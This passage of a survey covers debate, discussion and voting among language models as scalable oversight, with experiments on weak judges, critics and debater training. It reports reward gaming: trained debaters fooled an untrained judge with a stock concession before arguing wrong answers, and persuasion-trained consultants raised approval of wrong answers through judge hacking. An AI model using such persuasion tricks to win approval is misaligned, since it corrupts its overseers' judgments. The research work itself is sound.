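For Qwen, voting's overall lead came entirely from arithmetic (99% against 76% for two rounds of discussion) and GSM8K (94.0% against 88.7%). On the other five benchmarks, discussion matched voting or beat it by up to 2.7 points. For Llama, voting was ahead on five of the seven benchmarks. Each benchmark had at most 300 questions, so the small differences mean little.

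Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect no gain. In their model, each copy puts weights on the possible answers and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Each answer that a copy reads adds 1 to the weight of that answer. If the total weight is $S$, the right answer's share is $p$, and $c$ of the $n$ answers the copy reads are right, the new share is

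$$p' = \frac{Sp + c}{S + n}.$$

When the copies are equally likely to be right, $c$ is $np$ on average, so the expected value of $p'$ is $(Sp + np)/(S + n) = p$. For example, a copy might put a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, then read five answers (including its own). On average three are right, and its share for the right answer is 9 out of 15, still 60%. If all five are right, the share rises to 73%, and if all are wrong, it falls to 40%. These gains and losses cancel out on average, so the share is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

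Discussion can also weaken the final vote, because the copies have read the same answers and tend to make the same mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this as an effective number of voters,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly the copies' answers are correlated. With five copies and $\rho = 0.5$, the vote is worth only about 1.7 independent answers.

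The argument assumes that copies count answers without examining the reasoning behind them. A copy that noticed a mistake in another's solution would give that solution less weight. So under the theorem, discussion could still help, but only if the copies can tell good reasoning from bad. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies hardly changed from round to round, which suggests that these models had little ability to do so.

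Choi and colleagues then tried to steer the discussion towards correct answers. When they used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, well above voting. A version without the key, in which a copy keeps its answer if it matches the majority, reached 76.3% after two rounds. That beat ordinary discussion but not voting, which achieved 76.9% with a third as many answers.

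Voting doesn't work for open-ended text such as summaries. Choi and colleagues had copies of Qwen summarise 30 news articles and measured the word overlap with reference summaries. The best single copy scored 0.276, and the best copy after three rounds of discussion scored 0.283. Du and colleagues found that discussion improved biographies by 7.8 points, but they compared it only with a single draft. A fairer control would generate as many independent drafts as the discussion does and then select or combine them.

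### Reasoning models and other forms of discussion

Models that reason at length before answering change their answers less often during discussion. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode changed between 2.2% and 6.1% of its answers, compared with 42–90% for models of similar size without such reasoning. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, accuracy was 72.0% with discussion and 73.0% without communication. The share of problems that at least one copy solved fell from 75.0% to 73.0%, so discussion removed some right answers from the group. Discussion used 22,346 tokens per problem, about 12 times as many as a single answer.

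Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to the copies' incentives. Copies that seek consensus drop useful objections too early, while copies that compete mislead each other to win. Their alternative rewards informative and truthful messages, and it was better at finding errors than earlier forms of discussion. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found cooperative discussion more accurate than adversarial discussion. It also reports that Du and colleagues' method usually beat a single answer, but that comparison doesn't control for the number of answers. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, concludes that most researchers have adopted the same few design choices by convention, without systematically comparing them with the alternatives.

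### Training on discussions

If a group's answer is better than a single copy's, a model might learn to give the group's answer directly, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its own search. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) tried this without an answer key in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*. They first had to improve the discussions, because copies often preferred the longer of two solutions or adopted a wrong but confident answer. Such copying occurred in 28% of discussions among three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their new prompt requires each copy to say why its own answer might be wrong, name a flaw in two other solutions, and add a new reasoning step if it changes its answer.

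Training then repeats three steps:

1. The copies discuss a batch of questions until they agree or the rounds run out, in which case the majority decides.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving the group's answer $y^*$ on its own.
3. The trained model replaces its earlier version in the group.

For a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the reward is

$$r = 2\,[y = y^*] + 0.5\,[\text{correct format}] + 0.5\,e^{-|y|/120}.$$

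A correctly formatted response of 120 tokens earns 2.68 if its answer matches the group's and 0.68 if it doesn't. Agreement with the group counts for much more than format or brevity, even if the group is wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues report that six models gained an average of 8.92 percentage points on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, with gains ranging from 6.1 to 13.9 points. On GSM8K itself, the average gain was only about 3 points, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell by 2.4 points. One round of training produced nearly all of the improvement.

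The baselines were the original model and a discussion among untrained copies, which the trained models beat on GSM-Plus by an average of 2.4 points. Neither comparison matches compute. The trained model uses much less compute per question than the discussion because it needs only one answer, but it has had extra training that the original model did not. Showing that the discussion matters would require a control run that rewards agreement with a plain vote over the same number of independent answers. Without that control, the model may have learned only to reproduce the benefit of voting. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) found that a single model often stops improving when this kind of training is repeated, and that the group's answers tend to resemble each other in style and method.

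Liu and colleagues instead trained a model to reach the right answer after reading two of its own solutions, an ability that Choi and colleagues' argument leaves out. Their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, starts like ordinary RLVR, with the model writing eight answers to each mathematics problem. It then shows the model two of its solutions, in random order so that it can't learn to favour the first, and rewards it if its new answer is right. In the better version of the method, the model sees one solution for each of its two most common answers.

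An extension of the theory adds weight for a copy's own assessment of the solutions. In the earlier example, suppose this assessment adds 5 units of weight, 4 of them to the right answer. The expected share is then $(6 + 3 + 4)/20 = 65\%$ instead of 60%. The theory predicts smaller gains with each round as the copies' answers become more alike. On three of the four benchmarks, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell.

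The table compares the method with ordinary RLVR and gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks. The large vote uses 32 answers on three of the benchmarks and 4 on the fourth.

| Model and training | Single answer | Vote over 5 | Discussion (10 answers) | Large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, RLVR | 30.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-debate | 32.3% | 34.1% | 35.8% | 37.4% |
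| Qwen3-4B-Base, RLVR | 51.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, self-debate | 52.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, RLVR | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, self-debate | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% | 65.0% |

After RLVR, discussion added almost nothing to a vote over five answers, and it slightly lowered the largest model's accuracy. After self-debate training, it added 1.7 to 4.9 points. But the discussion used ten answers and the vote only five, so Huang and colleagues' objection applies here too. The large vote beat discussion for every model, though in most cases it used more answers. Training compute isn't matched either, because self-debate training generates 4 or 8 additional answers for each pair of solutions. Still, the training also improved single answers, so it helped even without a discussion.

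*Agon*, a method from July 2026, trains two different models together. One drafts a solution, and the other reads the draft while solving the same problem. Each earns a reward for outperforming the other. On hard mathematics problems, the pair solved twice as many on the first attempt as a model trained with ordinary RLVR. But the pair also works in two stages after training, so each question takes a draft as well as an answer. Like self-debate training, *Agon* relies on answers that can be checked. Srivastava and colleagues' method needs no answer key but, like voting, it requires answers that can be matched with one another.

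## Debates before a weaker judge, without training

Voting and discussion settle a question by counting matching answers. In the 2018 debate game, a judge weaker than the debaters decides instead. Training on the judge's verdicts makes sense only if a debate helps the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can test this without training a model, by having people or existing language models debate questions with known answers.

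### Reading tests with human debaters

Most of the early experiments used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words from the QuALITY reading test. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid freelance writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, using at most 500 characters plus one to three quotations. Judges could search the story but had only 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. On the half or so of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations as well. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not improve their accuracy, which was 71.7%.

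One possible reason was that the two writers worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues therefore added a counter-argument to each side and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per decision. With arguments and counter-arguments, the judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With only the story and the quotations, the figures were 74.8% and 17.5%. The judges did slightly better without the arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

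Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge altogether. Their debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

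$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability given to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, and one who reaches 90% after two extra rounds scores −0.25. The penalty for extra rounds discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story.

In the consultancy baseline, one person with twice as much space as a debater argued for an answer that was right half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies ($p = 0.04$), and the debates were about a third shorter. Judges scored −0.89 on average after debates and −1.24 after consultancies. The consultancy average was worse than the score for saying 50% and stopping at once, partly because of the penalty for extra rounds.

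Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued instead of humans. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotations, seldom engaged with its opponent's points, and was bad at lying. When it argued alone for a wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was human.

### Stronger debaters through best-of-N

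In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a gain with model debaters, after using search to improve their arguments. At each turn, the debating model wrote 16 arguments, and GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater had 150 words per round and a consultant had 300, so the judge read the same amount in both formats. A program again marked which quotations were genuine.

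| What the judge gets | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Searching for more persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. Accuracy rose in debate because persuasiveness rose more for the debater with the right answer than for the one with the wrong answer. It also rose when the judge was a different model from the one that had selected the arguments. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models already argue well for right answers, so selecting for persuasion mainly improves their arguments for wrong ones. The drop in accuracy is an example of judge hacking by best-of-N, which adding an opponent prevented in these experiments.

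Khan and colleagues used debaters that developers had fine-tuned to be honest, and do not know whether a deceptive model would behave the same way. Human judges who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than those who only read the finished debate.

### Why hidden information matters

In the experiments where debate clearly helped, the judge could not read the story. The judge therefore starts by guessing, and any relevant quotation is new information. The judge can also trust the quotation because the software has checked it. Khan and colleagues point out that without that check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell.

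An opponent is especially useful when a debater can hide evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The MNIST experiment also relied on hidden information.

When the judge can see all the evidence, neither side can hide any of it, so debate has to improve the judge's reasoning about it. That is harder, and no program can mark a step of reasoning as genuine. Parrish and colleagues' judges had only partial access to the evidence, because they could search the story but had no time to read all of it.

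Debate also looks good compared with a direct answer because the judge can't read the story. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judge was right 48% of the time without help and 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. Debate closed about 62% of that gap, with 75.6% accuracy. Reading the story is therefore better than relying on debate, which is useful when the judge can't read the evidence, for instance because it is too long or too technical.

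Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. In these tests, the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no article that the judge couldn't see. When the judge was weaker than the debaters but not too weak, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

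The consultancy baseline also has a problem, because the judge's accuracy depends on how often the consultant defends a wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), summarizing these experiments, stresses that consultancy did worse than debate when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusted such a consultant would be right 50% of the time. If the consultant could choose its own answer and were right on 75% of the questions, the same judge would be right 75% of the time. Michael and colleagues deliberately used the 50% version as a worst case of training on human approval. Kenton and colleagues also tested open versions, in which the consultant or one of the debaters chooses the answer to defend. They found that a weak judge's verdicts were less likely to reinforce wrong answers after an open debate than after an open consultancy.

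### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden evidence and without forced lying. The judge sees the whole problem, and both debaters say what they believe:

1. The proposer solves the problem and gives its answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the answer, and states with reasons whether it agrees.
3. In each of two further rounds, both write a speech at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds.
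4. The judge reads everything and decides whether the proposer's answer is right.

The main baseline is full consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer in two speeches, with no critic. Two shorter formats leave out the speeches. In opening-only consultancy, the judge sees only the problem and the answer, as in ordinary RLAIF. Opening-only debate adds the critic's first statement. All four formats use the same answer to each problem, so they differ only in what else the judge reads.

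The problems came from two collections whose answers can be checked automatically. CodeContests+ provided 976 programming problems with hidden tests, and ARC-AGI-2 provided 120 puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid.

Errors in the answer key can distort the results. In an earlier experiment on another collection, BigCodeBench, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the answers marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests and descriptions. For example, one task description called for a list of days including both the first and the last, but its test accepted only a list one day shorter. Both debaters wrote correct programs, which the judge approved even though they failed the test.

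### Macro-F1

The judge sorts answers into right and wrong. Plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves nearly everything, because the proposers are right more often than not. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives the two kinds of answer equal weight. Let $a$ be the number of right answers the judge approves, $b$ the number of wrong answers it rejects, and $e$ its total number of mistakes. Then

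$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+e} + \frac{2b}{2b+e}\right).$$

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge who approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70%, but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because $b$ is zero. A judge who approves 60 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.76. Accuracy rises by 10 points and macro-F1 by 35, so macro-F1 can rise much more than accuracy does.

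The table shows the change in macro-F1 when debate replaces full consultancy, multiplied by 100. The debaters are two copies of the same model.

| Task | Debaters (solve alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
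| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Macro-F1 is biased too, because it favours judges who approve and reject about equally often. A commenter raised this objection on *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later post about the same project. If half of the answers are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 when approving half of them, but 0.40 when approving 90%. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to approve, so debate could score higher than consultancy without helping judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

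In reply, Elasky and colleagues reported that accuracy rose by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose by 14.3, 14.0 and 13.1 points respectively. Any random guesser scores 50% on this measure, so the gains for these three pairs are real. Neither measure changed significantly for the other two pairs.

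Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. When the larger Qwen judge saw the critic's opening statement as well as the answer, it approved wrong answers 35.0 percentage points less often and right answers 1.8 points more often. Approving wrong answers matters most in training, where it rewards the model for producing them. The Opus judge, by contrast, was too strict on its own with puzzles it could not solve. With the critic's statement, it approved right answers 33.3 points more often, but also wrong ones 8.5 points more often.

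### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the problem and the answer. The judge also has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The critic's score was the macro-F1 of its decisions to agree or disagree. In the three pairs that improved, the critic scored well above the judge alone, and a judge that had read the critic's statement scored within 3 points of the critic. In the gpt-oss pair the critic scored slightly below the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it scored only 0.7 points above, so the judge had almost nothing to gain from reading the critic's statement. A more obvious measure, whether the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, did not predict the results, because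 this was true of every debater, including the two that didn't help their judges.

For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' written responses and counted how many correct verdicts included the judge's own working. In the three pairs that improved, the share was between 88% and 100% after both full consultancy and full debate. For the gpt-oss judge, it fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and for the small Qwen judge, it fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to cite the critic's disagreement as evidence without checking whether the objection was correct.

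The later post weakens this second explanation. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably fails on harder questions, which accounts for some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues still suspect that the judge mostly accepts the critic's opinion. The judge is instructed to check both sides, but it can write out a check and still follow the critic.

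If the judge ends up about as accurate as the critic, a developer could probably have used the critic's verdict as the reward without the judge. That would be risky if the critic gained from misleading people, but this one did not. The same commenter said that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that grades answers with some extra steps around it. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it is not adversarial debate. Their results therefore do not show whether a judge can resist a skilled opponent who is rewarded for winning, as the 2018 proposal requires.

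Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues call the first condition a hypothesis that fits their data. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't show whether meeting just one would be enough. The pairs differ in general ability too, and the debaters and judge always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. For the unsuccessful pairs, the test could reliably detect only gains of about 3 to 5 points or more, so debate may still have helped by a smaller amount.

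### A better judge needs less help

The size of the gain depends on how well the judge does without a critic. Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a judge as large as the debaters. They also tried a simpler prompt. The original told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through its own check.

| Judge | Prompt | Full consultancy | Full debate | Gain |
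|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 |

Debate scored about the same in all four cases, while consultancy's scores rose toward debate's. With the larger judge and the simpler prompt, the remaining gain was not statistically significant. Half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that led the smaller judge to overrule correct answers, and Elasky and colleagues treat +7.3 as the more reliable estimate for this pair. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in all four formats.

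Extra computation could also explain a gain, as it did when voting matched discussion. To test this, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants independently solve each programming problem and defend their answers. Adding the second consultant changed macro-F1 by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller pair. On code, a second consultant did not substitute for a critic, but the researchers did not run this control on the logic puzzles.

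### Rebuttals

The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the gain. In the three pairs that improved, full debate and opening-only debate had statistically indistinguishable scores, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. The two rounds of speeches from both sides therefore used extra computation but barely changed the results. Similarly, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used trained debaters, found judges equally accurate after one turn and after two.

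In the 2018 theory of debate, debaters need many statements to narrow a long argument down to one small dispute. In these experiments, however, the critic could usually state a decisive objection immediately, such as an input on which the program fails, and the judge could test it without hearing a reply. Rebuttals might still help in training, where a debater has to learn that its opponent can expose a false objection, but Elasky and colleagues did not train any models.

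### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their paper because a correct final number can hide faulty reasoning. In one trial debate, the proposer gave the right number after assuming an essential step, and the critic accepted the step without a proof. Both were scored as successful because the number matched the answer key. In June they added three collections of competition problems anyway, after correcting many of the labels in one. The table gives macro-F1 for the four formats.

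| Debaters and judge | Full debate | Opening-only debate | Full consultancy | Opening-only consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Full debate scored 15.5, 6.4 and 3.4 points higher than full consultancy across the three pairs, and Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes. Compared with opening-only consultancy, full debate scored 4.9 points higher for the first pair but 0.4 and 5.0 points lower for the second and third. Opening-only debate did not beat opening-only consultancy for those two pairs either, scoring 2.3 points lower for the second and the same for the third.

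The baseline matters so much here because the proposer's speeches misled the judges. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that full consultancy led judges to agree with wrong answers much more often than the other formats did. Debate may therefore beat full consultancy only by undoing the harm those speeches cause. The choice of baseline matters less on code and logic, where the three successful pairs gain 15 to 19 points over opening-only consultancy.

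Opening-only consultancy is the more relevant baseline for a developer deciding how to reward a model, because ordinary RLAIF already works that way and takes less compute than either full format. Compared with that baseline, full debate clearly improved the labels for three of the five code and logic pairs, but only one of the three mathematics pairs.

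## Debaters trained by self-play on reading comprehension

Most of the debaters in these tests were not trained to win debates. Training lets a model learn what convinces a judge, and some of what it learns may be unrelated to the truth. The first two training runs with language models, in 2023 and 2024, used the QuALITY reading test and hid the story from the judge, as Michael and colleagues had done.

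### Anthropic's run in 2023

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, asked whether models as capable as Claude 2 were good enough for debate research. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and each debater defended the one it was assigned. The team trained on 1,586 questions and tested on another 500.

The debaters wrote one speech each, without seeing the other's. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so these debaters only tried to answer objections they could foresee. They could quote as much of the story as they liked, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified. One debate was about whether a character called Dan had taken another, Blote, to a time machine factory or a prison. The debater for the factory quoted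 a directory entry for "Time, Incorporated". The debater for the prison, which was the right answer, quoted a passage about a barred door and a place "where they do time", but the program marked it as unverified. The program could flag a small copying error as well as an invented quotation, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

One model played both debaters. The judge, also a language model, gave each option a raw score (a logit), $\ell_A$ or $\ell_B$, and the speeches earned

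$$r_A = \ell_A - \ell_B, \qquad r_B = \ell_B - \ell_A .$$

This difference is the logarithm of the odds. If the judge gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%, the odds are 4 to 1, so the speech for A gets a reward of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and the speech for B gets −1.39. PPO then makes speeches like the first more likely and speeches like the second less likely.

In the initial experiments, the judge was not trained, and the debaters learned to exploit it. They opened every speech for a wrong answer by conceding that the right one "might appear to be correct" at first glance, which made the judge more likely to choose the wrong answer. Radhakrishnan then trained the judge alongside the debaters to predict the right answers, and the trick stopped being a problem. But this requires knowing the right answers. One suggested next step was to train a judge on tasks with known answers, then freeze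 it and use it on a new task.

The table shows the judge's accuracy on the test questions. The control was a second judge trained on the same answers but never given a speech.

| Training step | Judge with speeches | Judge without speeches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The benefit of reading the speeches grew from 5.9 to 10.7 points, but each row averages over debaters of different strengths, so the increase reflects the judge's training. The debaters learned to win more often, and best-of-N sampling made them stronger, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan thought this was probably due to the models' limited ability. When the two debaters differed in strength, accuracy depended heavily on which one had the right answer, although less so for the trained judge. The experiment had no consultancy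 baseline, so it doesn't show whether two opposing speeches helped the judge more than one would have.

### Direct preference optimization

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed and added several baselines. Their debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that could read a whole story. They first trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches by human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo, mixed with ordinary instruction data. Each debate had two rounds, and each debater saw the other's first speech before writing its second.

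The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on the verdicts of human judges in 1,611 earlier debates and consultancies. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong, but they came with confidence levels, which helped the judge learn to give realistic probabilities. The fine-tuning was also meant to stop the judge from siding with whoever was speaking. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

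Arnesen and colleagues then trained the debater with a form of direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a simpler alternative to RLHF. DPO needs no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons between texts. For a prompt $x$, a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$, it maximises the average of

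$$\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q_w - \beta \log q_l\big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)} .$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model in training gives a text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the original model gives it, and $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the ratios $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the preferred and the rejected text. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the original. At the start, both ratios are 1, so the expression in brackets is 0 and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Suppose the model becomes twice as likely to write the preferred text and half as likely to write the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used for the debaters, the expression in brackets becomes $0.5 \times (\ln 2 + \ln 2) = 0.69$, and $\sigma$ rises to 0.67. The updates are largest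 for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

DPO can do without a reward model because of a result about RLHF, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best model for that goal satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. When two texts answer the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels out of the difference between their rewards, and only the model's own probabilities remain.

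Standard DPO uses only the information about which text was better. Arnesen and colleagues also had the judge's confidence $C$ in each debater's side, so they set a target for how strongly the model should prefer one speech to the other:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma (C_0 - C_1)\big), \qquad \gamma = 7 .$$

If one speech leads to 80% confidence and another to 60%, the target is 0.80. If the figures are 55% and 54%, the target is only 0.52, and the pair has little effect on training. In a trial with one round of training, debaters trained this way beat those trained with standard DPO.

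### Self-play with branches

The pairs of speeches came from debates the model held with itself. One debater wrote two alternative opening speeches and its opponent wrote one. The first debater then wrote two alternative second speeches for each of its openings, which produced four versions of the debate, and the judge scored each one. For example, if the judge's final confidence in that debater is 80% and 60% after one opening, and 50% and 30% after the other, the first opening averages 70% and the second 40%. This gives one pair of openings and two pairs of second speeches to learn from.

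The procedure amounts to a very small tree search, used only to produce training data. Arnesen and colleagues collected 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, trained the debater on them, and then collected the same number from the improved model. They then went back to the debater as it was before DPO and trained it on all the pairs.

They tested the debaters on 433 other questions. The win rate, based on Elo ratings from matches between versions saved during training, rose from 31% before DPO to 67% at the end. The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its rounds against the version it started from. When each version debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the original ones ($p < 10^{-6}$). The judge had not changed, so this gain, unlike Anthropic's, came from the debaters. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill on both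 easier and harder questions, and a separately trained model that gave only one speech showed a similar trend.

### Consultants and a second judge

Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant in the same way, but with no opponent, and rewarded it for convincing the judge. The judge accepted the consultant's answer 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterward (the paper gives both 50% and 52%), but the judge's accuracy did not improve. If accuracy stays at 68%, the average for this format, a rise in acceptance from 36% to 50% means that acceptance rises by 14 percentage points for both right answers (from 54% to 68%) and wrong answers (from 18% to 32%).

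Arnesen and colleagues used the same consultants in two further formats to find out how much it matters that a consultant argues for only one answer. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a separate consultancy for each answer, and the verdict is the average of the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads the speeches for both answers together, but the consultants never see each other's. The table gives averages over the versions saved during training. The easier questions are the 66% on which the debater, before DPO, picked the right answer when it could choose.

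| Format | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beats single consultancy by 9 points. Scoring both sides accounts for 4 of those points, and reading the two sides together accounts for 3 more. The remaining 2 points are the combined effect of the debaters' replies to each other and of training against an opponent. The replies probably contributed little, since one round of speeches worked as well as two.

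With only one round, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge and differ only in how the models were trained. The judge's accuracy was equal for both at the start of training. From halfway through training, every version of the debater gave higher accuracy than every version of the consultant, though the debater's lead over the final consultant was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that training against an opponent produces more useful arguments even when the debaters can't reply to each other.

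After DPO, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in the trained consultant's second speech repeated its first speech.

To test whether the models had only learned what persuades one judge, Arnesen and colleagues also used GPT-4o without fine-tuning as a judge. Across versions of the models, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants' gains were therefore partly specific to the judge they trained against, which is consistent with judge hacking. The high correlation for debaters is less conclusive, because both judges came from OpenAI and may share weaknesses.

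### Judge accuracy and answer accuracy

In both runs, one debater always had to defend a wrong answer. Arnesen and colleagues set it up this way to imitate a misaligned model. In the 2018 proposal, debaters choose their own answers instead. An experiment that assigns sides cannot test whether training teaches debaters to choose true answers, and someone has to supply two candidate answers, one of them right.

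The debaters in the 2024 run had read the story and the judge had not, but the judge was probably the more capable model, since it was GPT-4-Turbo and the debaters had only 8 billion parameters. The run therefore provides little evidence about whether a judge can supervise models that reason better than it does. The increase in quotation could explain part of the 4-point gain, because a judge that sees more of the story should answer more questions about it correctly.

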